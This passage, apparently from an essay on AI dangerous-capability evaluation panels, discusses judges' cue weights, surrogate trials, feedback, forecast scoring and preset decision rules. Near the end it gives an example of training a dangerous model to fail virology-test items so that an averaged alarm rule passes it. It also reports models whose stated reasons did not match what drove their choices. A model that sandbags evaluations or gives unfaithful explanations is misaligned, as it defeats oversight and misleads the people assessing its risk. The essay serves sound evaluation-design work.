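S is the standard deviation of the judges' true weights, and E is the standard error of this judge's estimate. Suppose the panel's average weight for the benchmark is 0.30 and both S and E are 0.10. Trust is then 0.01 ÷ 0.02 = 0.5, so the judge's estimated weight falls from 0.50 to 0.40, and its margin of error falls from 0.20 to about 0.14. The estimate now exceeds the deserved weight by 0.20, which is less than the combined margin of error of 0.24, so we can no longer conclude that the judge over-relies on the benchmark.

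Eight people are too few to estimate S precisely. Even if the researchers knew each person's true weight, the 95% interval for S would run from about 0.07 to 0.20, which would put the adjusted weight between 0.37 and 0.46. The researchers should report results across that range.

A test for cut-offs needs profiles with middling values, because a steady rise and a sudden jump can look the same when judges rate only extreme cases. Pairs of profiles that differ in only one cue would be especially useful, such as a pair with virology scores of 0.20 and 0.24, on either side of the expert average of 0.221. The example judge's weights predict that the danger ratings for this pair would differ by about 3 points. If a judge used the expert average as a cut-off, the ratings would differ by much more. For scores of 0.40 and 0.60, both above that average, the weighted sum predicts a rise of about 17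 points, and a pure cut-off rule predicts none.

The researchers can then compare the rules by how well they predict new judgments, which Beckstead considers the real test of such models. They would fit each rule to 48 profiles, use it to predict the judgments of the other 12, and repeat with a different 12 until every profile had been predicted once.

AI models could also take the test and rate thousands of profiles, but researchers shouldn't replace the ratings with the models' own explanations. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had four models make simulated deployment decisions and choose whether to inspect further evidence first. The models often cited the probability of harm, which had little effect on their choices. The framing of the evidence sometimes had a strong effect, but they mostly didn't mention it. It would also be useful to give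 human panels a similar choice. Evaluators could start with two cues and request the others if they accept a delay, which would show which cues they consider worth waiting for.

### Outcomes to check each panel against

The right surrogate criterion depends on the threat.

| Threat | Surrogate criterion | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices making known biological weapons | Laboratory trial with a harmless organism | Whether beginners can complete a step with the model's help | Obtaining materials, production and release |
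| Skilled teams designing novel ones | Blind grading of plans by teams with the model but no specialist, and teams with a specialist but no model | Whether the model replaces the specialist in planning | Whether the plan would work |
| Cyberattacks | Timed attacks on simulated networks, with and without the model | Gains in speed and success against known defences | Who would attack, and how defenders would adapt |
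| Automated AI research | Research tasks randomly assigned to people with or without the model | Time saved on each task | Whether the whole field speeds up |

A panel scored against a convenient substitute could learn to weight evidence wrongly. For example, a panel scored against the computer tasks of Zhang and colleagues would learn to trust benchmarks more than a panel scored against the laboratory work of Hong and colleagues would.

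Trials should also record more than success or failure. Only nine people finished all the core tasks in the laboratory trial, so completion barely varied between participants. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* mentions signs that participants with AI needed fewer attempts, a difference that a pass rate would not show.

Cybersecurity is probably the best place to start, because researchers can repeat attacks on a simulated network with many models. Biology trials are so slow that, for now, a biology panel could measure the weights it uses but couldn't work out what they should be.

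### Showing judges their weights

Cognitive feedback is information given to judges about their own weights or the valid ones. Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992), in *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, had 133 undergraduates predict how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received one of four kinds of feedback, or none, and tried again. Students who learned how the cues related to wins improved, but those who saw only their own weights did no better than those who got no feedback. Showing students their own weights as well as the valid ones gave no extra benefit.

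*To thy own self be true* (Youmans and Stone, 2005) also found that showing people only their own weights did little to improve their accuracy. But in its experiment, in which participants judged survey respondents' incomes, seeing both sets of weights improved accuracy more than any other condition. The studies used different tasks and measures of accuracy, so it is hard to say which result would apply to an AI panel. Under either result, showing evaluators only a table of their own weights is unlikely to make them more accurate.

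This is a problem for AI safety because the useful half of the feedback is information about the valid weights, which nobody has. Guessing at those weights could even do harm. Youmans and Stone found that information about the task helped mainly by making people's judgments less spread out and more consistent, so evaluators who received wrong weights might become consistently wrong.

A panel's own weights could still have other uses. The chief executive could use them to check whether a judge who claims to rely on trials is mostly following a benchmark, and colleagues could use them to find out why they disagree.

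### Independent ratings and scored predictions

Two other remedies don't require valid weights. The simpler one is to have evaluators submit ratings before they talk to each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes this procedure for estimating how much AI helps attackers. In its version, experts also do calibration exercises, and experienced forecasters question their reasons during the discussion.

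Averaging judges' ratings reduces error when their errors differ. If eight judges make equally large and independent errors, the typical error of their average is 35% of one judge's. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it is 75%. Discussion can correct a misunderstanding or spread it, and colleagues who have worked with the same model for weeks probably share errors before any discussion begins. Collecting separate ratings at least preserves a record of the disagreement, with almost no extra effort.

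The other remedy is to score predictions about events that will happen soon. Before a new laboratory trial, for example, each evaluator could give the probability that more than 10% of participants with AI will finish the core tasks. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If 10% or fewer finish, a forecast of 70% scores 0.49 and a forecast of 20% scores 0.04.

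Parry and colleagues have already collected forecasts of this kind. Evaluators might not learn much from their scores, given what Karelaia and Hogarth found about outcome feedback. The scores would be more useful for deciding whose opinion deserves more weight, once there were enough questions to separate skill from luck. Even then, someone who forecasts laboratory trials well might misjudge what terrorists would do.

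### Rules fixed in advance

A company could also decide how to combine the evidence before it sees the results. The simplest rule converts each cue to standard deviations, averages them with equal weights and flags a model if the average exceeds a fixed level. This rule needs no data on harm. If the cues correlate with each other at 0.73, its results correlate at 0.98 with those of the example judge, who gave half the weight to one benchmark. The exact weights therefore matter mainly for unusual models.

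The evidence for formulas is good in familiar tasks. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that bootstrapping produced a larger average gain where there was an objective outcome. They also cite a review of 136 medical and psychological studies in which formulas typically did as well as people or better. In one exception, where ten clinicians estimated IQ from inkblot tests, the formulas reduced achievement by 0.17 in one analysis and 0.14 in another.

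None of this research involved a threat that had never occurred, and a formula can't account for a danger that nobody listed, such as the accidental gap in Anthropic's biology filters. Preset levels also go out of date. *One Capability or Many?* cites a finding that nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated and that older ones were more likely to be.

Developers can also train a model to pass a published rule. Suppose the alarm sounds at an average of 1.0, and a dangerous model scores 1.2 on all five cues. If its developer trains it to fail questions like those on the virology test, that score might drop to 0 while the other four stay the same. The average would then be 0.96, and the model would pass. A person who saw four high results and one low one would probably ask why the one was low.

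Human discretion is vulnerable too, and outsiders can more easily notice a company breaking a rule than reinterpreting evidence. The sensible compromise is to let the rule trigger safeguards but never clear a model by itself. Evaluators could add protections whenever they saw a new danger, but they would need written reasons and an outsider's agreement to dismiss an alarm. This would cause more false alarms, which would burden biologists and security researchers.

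The rule should also expire, because developers are actively building some of the abilities whose absence makes their models safe. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* makes this point and asks developers to state what behaviour would invalidate their argument. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests assigning independent evaluators at random to reduce conflicts of interest, which would stop a company from choosing a lenient outsider to approve its exceptions. The panel should record its ratings before it sees the rule's result, so that each release adds a usable case to the next study of the panel's weights.
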